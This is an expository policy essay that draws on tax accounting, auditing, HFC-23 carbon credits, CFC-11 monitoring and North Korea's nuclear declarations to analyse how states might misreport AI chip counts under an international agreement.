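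Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, tested how bringing the two sets of accounts closer together affects the profits that companies report to investors. They studied a change in US law that made some companies switch their tax calculations from the cash method, which counts income when the money arrives, to the accrual method, which counts income when the company earns it. Investors' accounts already used the accrual method. After the switch, these companies' reported profits became less informative to investors than those of similar companies that the change did not affect. The law changed only the tax rules, but it gave managers a tax reason to record income later in investors' accounts too.

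Reporting a single profit figure to both investors and the tax office also removes a source of information. Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin (2005), in *Evidence for the Possible Information Loss of Conforming Book Income*, compared how well book and taxable profit each explained share returns. They estimated that investors would lose about half of the information in book profit if companies had to calculate it by the tax rules.

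Comparisons between countries suggest the same. Atwood, Drake and Myers (2010), in *Book-tax conformity, earnings persistence and the association between earnings and future cash flows*, measured how much tax varied among companies with similar book profits in each country, and took little variation to mean that the country tied the two figures closely together. In countries with a closer tie, a year's profit was a poorer guide to the company's later profits and cash flow. Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin (2015), in *The association between book-tax conformity and earnings management*, used a similar measure for 34 countries between 1996 and 2007. They found more signs of manipulation, such as profits that are much smoother than the company's cash flow, where the tie was closer.

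That is the opposite of what Desai's argument predicts, but countries with close ties also differ in their courts, stock markets and accounting rules, any of which could affect manipulation. *A clearer picture of corporate tax avoidance* (George Mason University, 2025) describes a study of 112,980 companies in the European Union that avoids some of this difficulty by following changes in tax rates between 2005 and 2020. The study compared companies whose tax rate changed with others whose rate stayed the same, and found that book profits moved in the opposite direction to the rate. When tax went up, companies reported less profit to both investors and the tax office. When a company uses the same profit figure for both, a misreport meant for the tax office can therefore reach investors as well.

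### The US minimum tax on book profits

The US moved part of the way towards a single figure with the corporate alternative minimum tax, which took effect in 2023. It applies to corporations whose book profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years. If a company's ordinary tax bill is less than 15 per cent of its adjusted book profit, it pays the difference.

Congress had tried something similar from 1987 to 1989. According to Oyama, half of any excess of book profit over taxable profit counted as income under a 20 per cent minimum tax, so an extra dollar of book profit could cost a company ten cents. Five early studies found that companies likely to owe the tax reported lower profits. According to Hanlon (2025) in *Tax Research in Accounting*, Choi, Gramlich and Thomas re-examined all five in 2001 and concluded that the studies' methods were too flawed to settle whether companies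 had responded to the tax; in 2020, Dharmapala found a strong response.

Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, found almost no sign that companies report lower book profits when those profits are taxed. He corrected for the fact that companies with unusually high book profits in one year tend to report lower ones the next, whatever the tax rules. By his estimate, a 10 per cent cut in what a company keeps of each dollar of book profit would hardly change the profit it reports, although his margin of error allows a change of about 6 per cent in either direction. He concludes that companies have strong reasons other than tax to report high profits. If he is right, a tax of this size is too small to offset the incentive to report high profits to the stock market.

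When Hanlon reviewed the field in late 2025, it was still unclear whether companies had lowered their book profits in response to the new tax. The evidence since 2024 is mostly indirect. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* examines share prices as the law went through Congress. Companies targeted by the tax lost about 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of their value. Those best placed to escape it by adjusting their accounts did no better than the rest, so investors gave no sign of expecting this kind of avoidance.

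Andrew Belnap and Jeffrey Hoopes surveyed 64 corporate tax executives and reported the results in Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026). About 60 per cent said the tax had not changed their company's tax planning, 23 per cent said planning had increased and 13 per cent said it had decreased. The survey went to people with an interest in the tax or a suspected liability, so it does not represent companies in general. Hoopes had also campaigned with Hanlon against the tax before it passed.

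One reason for the weak response may be that the tax reaches so few companies. Ethington, Hoopes and Thornock (2025), in *The Corporate AMT Raises Little Revenue. Rescore And Repeal It*, searched companies' annual reports and found that many discussed the tax but few paid it. In the filings for 2024, only 15 public companies reported paying, and five of those paid a combined $572 million. Congress's forecasters had expected more than $34 billion that year. Blouin and Born (2024), in *The Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, had already estimated from public accounts that revenue would fall far short. Congress and the Treasury had also softened the tax by letting companies use several ordinary tax rules, including those on depreciation, when calculating the profit it covers. As Hanlon notes, a lack of response to such a mild tax would not show that taxing book profit has no effect.

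She also suggests that managers could get around a single profit figure by lowering the official profit, which the tax office uses, and directing investors to an unofficial "adjusted" profit that leaves out selected costs. Many companies already publish such figures. A state could similarly file a modest declaration with inspectors while its diplomats told the payer about a much larger programme.

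### How auditors test for overstatement and omission

Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's accounts, choose where to start a test according to which way they think the company would lie. With assets, they mostly worry about overstatement, so they start from the books and check that the assets exist, which is called vouching. For example, they choose entries from the stock list and look for the items in the warehouse. If the books show that a customer owes money, they write to the customer or check whether the money arrived later.

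With debts, auditors worry more that the company has left some out. They check for this by tracing, which means starting from goods in the warehouse, delivery notes, suppliers' statements and payments made after year end, and looking for the matching entry in the books. They don't start from the company's list of debts because a missing debt would not be on it. If the company paid in January for goods that arrived in December, its December accounts should show a debt. Auditors may also write to regular suppliers that the company claims to owe little or nothing, since it could have left out a large debt to one of them.

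A dishonest company can prepare for either test. An auditor who traced the empty-box sale from the books to the shipping record would have found that a shipment had left. Checking for payment would have been harder to defeat, because no real customer was going to pay. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, a company borrowed against tanks supposedly full of oil that held mostly water. Inspectors' samples contained oil because a layer of it floated on top, and the company also pumped the same oil from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors counting chips could be fooled in a similar way if a state can move the chips between visits and the inspectors do not record which ones they have seen.

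Double-entry bookkeeping also helps auditors, because it records every transaction in two places. An invented sale on credit adds to revenue, but it also adds a debt that the customer will never pay. Managers must eventually write off that debt or cover it with another lie. An auditor who finds the false debt has also found the false revenue. Likewise, a missing bill leaves either an expense or some goods unrecorded. Because of these links, auditors can test each item mainly for overstatement or mainly for understatement and still have a good chance of finding errors of the other kind.

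A state can list 10,000 chips that don't exist without changing any other figure, unless the agreement also requires the state to report purchase records, electricity use or something else that should rise with the number of chips.

When two audiences rely on the same figure, auditors also have to decide how large an error they can ignore. Hanlon, drawing on work with Michelle Nessa, asks whether auditors of financial accounts would have to become tax auditors too once a tax depends on book profit. An error too small to matter to investors in a multinational could still decide whether the company owes tax in one country. Similarly, an error of a few hundred chips in an AI declaration would hardly affect the payment to a state that declares 60,000, but a few hundred advanced chips in one hidden cluster would far exceed what the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities.

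### Applying this to AI declarations

If a company reports the same profit figure to investors and the tax office, it pays tax on any profit it invents. Limits on AI chips would not discourage a state from claiming chips it does not have, because the state gives up nothing when the limits apply to chips that do not exist.

The coalition could try to imitate a tax by charging for each declared chip. Take the example of the state that has 60,000 chips and receives $3,000 for each one it declares. Suppose the charge is $330 a year, or 11 per cent, close to the average that the accused companies paid. A phantom chip would still earn the state $2,670, so the charge would not deter the state from inventing chips. Without an existence check, stopping the state from hiding real chips would still take an expected penalty of $5,000 per chip. With a perfect existence check, the penalty needed would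 rise from $2,000 to $2,330, because the state would earn less by declaring a real chip. To deter invention without encouraging concealment, the coalition has to penalise phantom chips alone, for example by fining false entries.

Separate declarations for payment and limits might therefore be better than a single one, provided that the state had to explain every difference between them. Hanlon reports that the gap between book and taxable profit appears to contain information about both aggressive tax planning and the quality of a company's accounts. The gap would not expose every false report, since companies that paid tax on all their invented profits left no gap, but merging the two figures would lose this evidence in the other cases.

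A coalition should also expect declared totals to change once money depends on them, even if nobody lies. After 2017, US companies could exempt more foreign profit from tax if they held more tangible assets abroad. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues later estimated that the change in the law would raise investment in such assets by 13 per cent in the long run. Hanlon warns that some of their tests used a tax form whose asset figures had not affected anyone's tax bill before 2017. Afterwards companies had a reason to list everything they owned, so some of the apparent growth may have been assets they already had but had not listed. A state that counted its chips carelessly before an agreement could likewise report many more afterwards without buying any or making up figures.

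The greatest difference is in enforcement. An American company's investors and tax office can rely on the same courts. Its auditors can examine its books and write to its bank, the SEC can fine it, and prosecutors can seek to imprison its managers. States in an AI agreement would have no common court, auditor or prosecutor. Inspectors could see only what a government agreed to show them or what other governments had found out. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew could calculate how much tax companies paid on invented profits because the companies published corrected accounts after the SEC accused them. If the coalition paid a state for chips that did not exist, nobody could force the state to publish a corrected declaration, and the coalition might never learn how many of the chips were invented.

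## Refrigerant factories paid to destroy a waste gas

From the mid-2000s, a United Nations scheme paid refrigerant factories in developing countries to destroy a greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. It paid so much that the factories could profit by producing more of the gas, much as a state might buy extra chips in order to be paid for them. After the payments ended, governments reported that factories were still destroying nearly all of the gas, but atmospheric measurements showed that they were not.

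### A waste gas worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Factories make it by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. Sometimes the reaction replaces all three, which produces HFC-23, a gas with few uses. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23. The scheme treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its effect on the climate. Most factories in rich countries were already destroying the gas voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it.

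The scheme was the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Developed countries and their companies bought the credits and counted them towards their emission limits.

Wara (2008) calculated what a factory could earn by destroying HFC-23 in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*. Making one kilogram of the refrigerant HCFC-22 typically produced 30 grams of HFC-23 as waste, with the same warming effect as 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that waste earned €3.51 and cost about €0.09. The kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so the factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product.

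Credit prices later rose above €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, and 19 of these projects received more than 540 million credits. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, and expected buyers of credits to pay hundreds of millions of euros for it.

The scheme paid only for cuts that would not have happened anyway, so a government that ordered its factories to destroy the gas would have ended their right to credits. China instead taxed the income from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent, which gave the state a reason not to regulate.

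### Making more waste in order to destroy it

Before the scheme issued any credits, an outside auditor had to certify that the factory had measured and destroyed the gas. Most plants destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of it, according to *Approaches for AM0001*, a note from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) by the panel that advised the scheme on its methods. These projects would have passed an existence check, because the gas existed and the factories destroyed it. But the auditors' meters could not show how much gas the factories would have made without the payments.

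A factory could produce more HFC-23 by making more refrigerant or by running the process less efficiently. Engineers normally try to keep the proportion of HFC-23 low because making it uses up raw materials. At €10 a credit, however, raising it from 2 to 3 per cent of refrigerant output would earn the factory another €1.17 for every kilogram of refrigerant.

The scheme's Executive Board foresaw the problem. It admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it used their records from those years to set two caps. A factory could claim credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its best year. It could claim for waste only up to its lowest yearly waste rate in that period, or 3 per cent if that was lower.

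A factory that expected these rules could gain by making more refrigerant during the years that would set its cap. Wara found that output at participating factories grew by 50 per cent over that period, whereas analysts had predicted growth of 33 per cent for the industry in developing countries. Some of these factories could switch between several gases, so they could make more HCFC-22 without building anything. Wara could not establish whether the factories were responding to demand for the refrigerant or to the prospect of credits.

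*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for a rule change by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (then called CDM Watch), analysed 163 monitoring reports from after the payments began. At many factories the waste rate had varied considerably between 2000 and 2004. Once they could earn credits, 11 of them kept it at or just above the highest rate they could claim for.

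Two factories also had periods when they could earn no credits because they had used up their yearly allowance. Both produced much less waste during those months. The factory at Changshu in China had never reported a yearly waste rate below 1.64 per cent before the scheme. Between December 2008 and April 2009 it averaged 1.1 per cent while making a normal amount of refrigerant, according to UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*. The rate went back up when the factory could earn credits again.

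Refrigerant output also tracked the crediting rules. The UN panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached their cap. One had been making 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its cap and shut down in April 2008. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded from the project data that the scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 these factories made.

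The Changshu comparison is especially persuasive because it follows one factory with and without the payment, but only two factories allow this comparison. The panel noted that the waste rate also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst. Some of the extra refrigerant may have replaced competitors' output, in which case world output rose by less than the paid factories' output did. Carbon Pulse describes research that found the scheme gave some projects too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out. That would matter for the climate, but it would not change the evidence that individual factories adjusted their waste to the payment.

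### Russian factories after the caps were lifted

A sister scheme, Joint Implementation, issued credits for projects in industrialised countries. Two Russian chemical sites earned them by destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, an even more powerful greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes what happened at the sites when the caps ended.

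In 2008 and 2009, two of the three Russian projects followed the same caps as factories in developing countries. In June 2011 they dropped the caps and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste at both sites had already begun to rise abruptly in the second quarter of 2011, to levels they had never reported before, and it stayed high. Output changed little, and the increase came mostly from more waste per unit of output. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the Russian projects received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued for the periods without caps.

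In Russia, it is less certain that all of the gas existed. The third project, which covered sulphur hexafluoride at a factory in Perm, won approval in 2011 or 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008. It reported waste equal to 16.9 per cent of useful output for 2008 to 2010, compared with 2 per cent before it could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The two projects covering this gas claimed to prevent the release of 93 to 199 tonnes a year, but in Russia's national inventory, the country's emissions from this source never exceeded 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007.

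The auditors did not resolve such contradictions. The two sites said in their original documents that they had already been destroying part of their HFC-23 before the projects began, which reduced the credits they could claim, but in 2011 they said they had destroyed none. One auditing firm confirmed the first version and another confirmed the second. Some of the monitoring data also showed more HFC-23 going into the incinerator than the factory had generated, and the auditor did not object.

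The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports Kollmuss as saying that the researchers could point to the timing but could not prove fraud. It also quotes a Russian carbon-market expert who rejected the accusation. Host countries could choose whether to involve Joint Implementation's international supervisory committee, and only 3 per cent of the credits came from projects it had overseen.

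### Cutting off the payments

In 2010 the Executive Board suspended its rules for HFC-23 projects after the UN panel confirmed major loopholes in them, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The panel then recommended paying for waste only up to 1 per cent of refrigerant output, whatever the factory's own record, so that a factory would gain nothing by exceeding that rate. The panel had warned that a lower rate might not be enough if demand for the refrigerant, HCFC-22, fell, because factories could still make unwanted refrigerant to earn credits on the waste. The Board later revised the rules, and from 2013 the European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system, the largest market for them.

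*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a reply to Schneider's article, argues that better estimates of how much waste gas a factory would normally make would not have solved the Board's problem. A company can start a polluting project that would be unprofitable without credits. Once the project is running, the Board can either pay the company to destroy the gas or refuse and watch the company release it. Paying does less harm, so the Board pays even if it knows exactly why the project exists. The company expects this and goes ahead. In Calel's model, the Board cannot solve this by refusing a few times to seem tough, because the companies still do best by continuing to produce.

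The Board was tougher than the model predicts, because it refused to admit new factories, but this had the drawback that Calel describes. In 2009, developing countries made about 558,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and the UN panel estimated that production lines outside the scheme made about 288,000 tonnes of it. If those lines produced waste gas equal to 3 per cent of their output and destroyed none of it, they released the equivalent of about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year.

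An AI coalition that refused to pay for chips bought after a certain date would face a similar choice, because a state that bought more chips for its own reasons would have no financial reason to place them under supervision. If the coalition made exceptions for states that had already bought such chips, other states would have a reason to buy some and wait for their own exception.

Ending the payments also ended some of the restraint. BusinessGreen reported that refrigerant producers threatened to release large amounts of HFC-23 after the bans on credits for the gas. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) reports that destruction under the scheme fell to zero by the end of 2014. For almost three years, Indian factories could legally release all the HFC-23 they produced. Global emissions rose from 9,600 tonnes in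 2009 to 14,500 in 2014. The rise was smaller than reported refrigerant production implied, so Stanley and colleagues think some factories kept their incinerators running without the credits.

### Emissions missing from the reports

China then reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017. In October 2016, India ordered its factories to destroy the gas. If China's reports had been accurate and India's factories had complied, global emissions would have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes a year.

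Stanley and colleagues compared these figures with air samples from five monitoring stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. HFC-23 lasts more than two centuries in the atmosphere, so nearly all the gas that factories have ever released is still there. Scientists can therefore estimate a year's emissions from the rise in its concentration, with a small correction for the gas that breaks down. In 2018 the concentration rose by 1.1 parts per trillion, which amounts to roughly 14,000 tonnes of gas across the whole atmosphere. Using a full model of how air circulates, Stanley and colleagues estimated that year's emissions at 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest on record.

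In 2017, measured emissions exceeded the figure based on government reports by about 12,500 tonnes. The excess emissions from 2015 to 2017 had the same effect on the climate as 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Spain emits in a year. A fault in the measurement method probably doesn't explain the gap, because the method's results had matched the reports before 2006 and again between 2009 and 2012, when the reports included the destruction that the UN scheme was paying for.

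The stations' measurements did not show who was responsible. China may not have achieved its reported cuts, or factories somewhere may have been making HCFC-22 that no government had reported. Stanley and colleagues think China probably missed its target. For China's figures to be right, emissions from India would have had to rise by 690 per cent in two years, or those from developed countries by 780 per cent. They could not judge whether India had kept its promise, because its share was too small to stand out in the global total.

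Since January 2020, the Kigali Amendment, an addition to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, has required the countries that joined it to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production as far as practicable. Adam and colleagues reported in 2024 that global emissions had fallen from a peak of about 17,000 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still about five times what governments had reported. Measured emissions from eastern China were also well above the official figures. Richer countries have had similar discrepancies. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Super greenhouse gas HFC-23 vented in Europe* cites findings by Empa, a Swiss research institute, that cast doubt on European countries' reported emissions.

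### CFC-11 after the factories closed

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol banned its production because it destroys the ozone layer. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing it. In 1999 the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. China announced in 2007 that it had ended production, apart from small amounts for exempt uses such as inhalers.

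In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain such a sudden increase, so they suspected new production in eastern Asia.

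The following year, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which were close enough to record bursts of polluted air, and worked out where the wind had come from each time. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with a margin of error of 3,000 tonnes. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because much of the world had no station near enough.

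The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected the industry, closed illegal producers and prosecuted offenders, but said the quantities it found were too small to account for the emissions. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the year before. The timing suggests the publicity and inspections brought emissions down.

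The findings showed that China's reports of almost no CFC-11 production were wrong, but not that the government knew this or that the companies behind the new production had taken money to close. The Multilateral Fund had paid to close known factories. Demand for a cheap foaming agent remained, and new producers could meet it from small, undeclared workshops.

### What air measurements could not count

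Measuring the air showed whether emissions reports were complete, without requiring a list of factories or permission to visit them. Gas from a workshop that a company keeps out of the official records still drifts across borders, and stations in other countries can measure total emissions. If the total is much larger than governments report, something is missing from the reports.

This method detects only gas that escapes. Suppose one refrigerant factory makes 100 tonnes of HFC-23 and burns all of it, while another makes 300 tonnes to earn more credits and burns all of that. Neither adds anything to the air, so the UN scheme could not have used air measurements to find out which factory was inflating its waste. Nor could it have used them to identify a third factory that made and burned 100 tonnes but claimed to have burned 300. The measurements that exposed the missing emissions therefore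 cannot detect the excess Russian credits, whether the factories made the extra gas or only reported it. Investigators had to use the factories' own records to compare what each one produced when it could earn credits with what it produced when it could not.

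## North Korea's plutonium declaration and the inspection at Kumchang-ri

In 1992 North Korea told international inspectors that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, but their samples soon suggested that it had separated more, so it had probably understated the amount. In 1999, after the United States had promised food aid, North Korea let American officials into a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri that they suspected was a secret nuclear site, and they found the tunnels empty. North Korea had gained from the American overestimate, even though it had always denied that the site was nuclear.

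### The 1992 declaration

Plutonium forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor. To use it in weapons, a state must separate it chemically from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. During the 1980s, American intelligence agencies saw North Korea building a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and then a long, narrow building that looked like a reprocessing plant. *Presentations by David Albright* (2000), by the nuclear analyst of that name, reports that some analysts found the building too obvious. They suspected it was a decoy that would give North Korea political leverage by suggesting a capability it did not have, and that the real plant was somewhere else.

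North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea submitted a list of its nuclear material. It said that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods, in a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) points out that the declared amount was too small for a bomb. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, toured the unfinished building that month and had no doubt that it would count as a reprocessing plant once complete, which made it unlikely that the building was a decoy.

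The government also invited the IAEA to visit any site, declared or not. The foreign minister told an American delegation that the agency could see "anything it likes", according to the delegation's report, which the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted.

### What the samples showed

The inspectors sampled the plant's waste and wiped surfaces inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. One type of plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago someone purified the plutonium. North Korea had declared a single round of separation in 1990, but the samples pointed to rounds in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

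The plutonium and the waste also contained different mixes of plutonium isotopes, which should have been the same if both came from the same fuel. According to Albright, the inspectors compared this to finding one red glove and one yellow glove, each of which must have a partner somewhere. They also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed.

These tests could not show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra fuel came from an old research reactor, it would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, but fuel from the newer Yongbyon reactor could have yielded several kilograms. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box results. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13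 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount.

The inspectors had found evidence of concealment while checking material that North Korea had shown them. They could do so because separating plutonium leaves waste and residues that must match the plutonium produced. Chips in a declared data centre hold no similar evidence of chips hidden in another building.

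### The sites North Korea would not open

Satellite photographs suggested where the missing waste might be. They showed that North Korea had covered one apparent waste site with earth and landscaped it. At another site, near the Radiochemical Laboratory, it had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building. Earlier photographs showed trenches between that building and the laboratory.

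In September 1992 the North Koreans allowed inspectors two short visits. The first was to a site unrelated to nuclear work, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). It was probably the coal plant where, according to Albright, the North Koreans took the inspectors instead of the building they had asked to see. Three days later the inspectors entered that building under military escort, without their equipment, and saw only one storey.

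When the IAEA asked to return and take samples from below ground, North Korea withdrew its open invitation. It said the sites were military and the agency was relying on information from another country. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, which its agreement with North Korea allowed when the state's information was inadequate. But the same agreement provided for inspectors to get access to additional sites "in agreement with" the state. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board found it in breach on 1 April.

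In 1994 North Korea also unloaded the Yongbyon reactor before the IAEA could select fuel rods from known positions and test whether they had been there since 1986. The inspectors lost their best chance of learning whether North Korea had removed an earlier load of fuel. The country's refusals strengthened the suspicion that it had a hidden stock, though the Iraqi case in the next section shows that a refusal can be misleading.

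### The freeze and its price

The United States and North Korea settled the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop work at its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get two modern reactors that were less suited to making weapons material and had a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts. Until they were ready, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. By 1999 the estimated cost of the reactors was $4.6 billion.

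North Korea's own three reactors would together have produced about 255 megawatts of electricity, and only the smallest, at 5 megawatts, was running, so the payment makes little sense as compensation for lost electricity. It bought a halt to future plutonium production, which Albright estimated the two unfinished reactors would have increased more than tenfold. Unlike the fictitious expansion in the earlier AI example, these two reactors were under construction, and the IAEA had visited both.

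The agreement did not require North Korea to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until it was due to receive the key nuclear parts of the new reactors. Until then, inspectors at Yongbyon checked that the reactors and plants covered by the freeze stayed idle. They had no right under the deal to search the rest of the country. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency never managed to verify the 1992 declaration.

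### Suspicion at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge underground excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres north-west of Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military construction crew that built Yongbyon was working there, and nearby dams and pipes could have cooled a reactor. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that a South Korean opposition politician claimed North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

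Others doubted that there was a nuclear plant at all. Building a reactor underground is very difficult, and FAS notes that workers had not yet begun pouring cement for foundations. Quinones (1998), the State Department's former North Korea desk officer, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that American intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy.

North Korea said the site had nothing to do with nuclear activities but was sensitive for national security. It demanded $300 million, in cash or the equivalent, for a single visit, according to a state news agency dispatch in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 29 January 1999* (1999). It could ask for so much because the Clinton administration needed to clear up the suspicion. Congress had approved $35 million for fuel oil but would release it only if the president certified that North Korea was doing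 no nuclear work outside the 1994 agreement. If the site stayed closed, the freeze at Yongbyon might collapse, which would matter far more than whatever was in the tunnels.

North Korea had no need to boast about Kumchang-ri, because denying that it was building a reactor there while withholding access left American fears intact. Claiming to be building one would have meant admitting that it was breaking the agreement.

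On 16 March 1999 the United States and North Korea announced a deal that allowed an American team to visit the whole Kumchang-ri site in May, return a year later, and keep returning while concerns remained. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reproduces a statement in which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States had not agreed to "compensation" for access and also announced an agricultural project for North Korea.

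### Whether the food was a payment

Under the project, a group of American charities would supply 1,000 tons of seed potatoes, and the US government would give 100,000 tons of food to North Koreans who worked on projects such as river embankments. *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, records the official position that the project was humanitarian aid and a modest step towards better relations. It also cites an account by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that North Korea had granted the inspections in return for at least 500,000 tons of new food aid. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* notes that press reports of a confidential document gave the same figure.

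In September 1999 a North Korean official called American support for the project an "admission fee" for visiting suspected nuclear sites, according to a document that GAO reviewed.

The timing also suggests a connection between the food aid and the inspection. On 17 May, the day before the inspectors' visit began, the United States announced another 400,000 tons of food, bringing its total for the year to 600,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. But the United States had already given 500,000 tons in 1998, and a UN appeal for more food was open.

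How much North Korea gained from the inspection depends on what it would have received without one. The carbon-credit scheme had the same difficulty with waste gas. If American food aid would have stayed at its 1998 level, the inspection brought an extra 100,000 tons, the same amount as the new project, which had a total budget of $27.4 million. If Congress's anger would otherwise have stopped all food aid, the inspection saved 600,000 tons.

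NTI values those 600,000 tons at about $300 million, which would mean North Korea got its original asking price in food. That valuation looks high. At the project's budgeted cost of about $274 per ton, the food would have cost roughly $160 million, and GAO put all American food aid since 1995 at less than $400 million. A Los Angeles Times editorial at the time, *Crack in N. Korea's Door*, said the aid would cost considerably less than $300 million.

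Farmers planted the potatoes late, a typhoon struck before the harvest, and the main crop came to about 3,000 tons instead of the 8,400 to 12,600 that an expert had forecast in July. North Korean officials said that a third of the American seed potatoes had arrived damaged, but the charities had no specialist there to check. Some of the charities' monitors suspected that local officials had exaggerated the number of workers and given the extra food to other needy people. Other monitors assumed that the numbers were right if the work was finished. The monitors had to give a week's notice of visits and could not choose sites at random, so they could not establish whether the numbers were right.

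### Inside the tunnels

Fourteen Americans visited the site between 20 and 22 May 1999. They walked through the tunnels several times, measured them and filmed them. According to the official account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment.

The State Department concluded that the Kumchang-ri site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly suited to reprocessing, although North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, and nobody has established what the tunnels were for.

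Critics suspected that North Korea had used the months before the visit to remove equipment, and satellite images had reportedly shown more vehicles and people at the site. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, answered in the department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would arrive. The bare rock at the site supports his answer, because a state can truck out machinery before an inspection more easily than it can hide the foundations and shielding of a nuclear plant.

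After North Korea agreed in principle to allow access, an official in Washington said this suggested the site was probably empty, according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 December 1998* (1998). That reasoning is sound only if the visit goes ahead. A state with an empty tunnel would accept a fee for access, while a state with a secret plant would refuse if it valued the secret more than the fee. But either state would promise access if the promise alone were enough to end the suspicion.

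### Charging to clear a false suspicion

The inspection corrected a false belief by showing that a feared site contained no hidden capacity, just as the CORONA satellites had shown that most of the feared Soviet missiles did not exist. Unlike the satellites, American inspectors needed permission, so North Korea could ask for money before letting them correct their own mistake.

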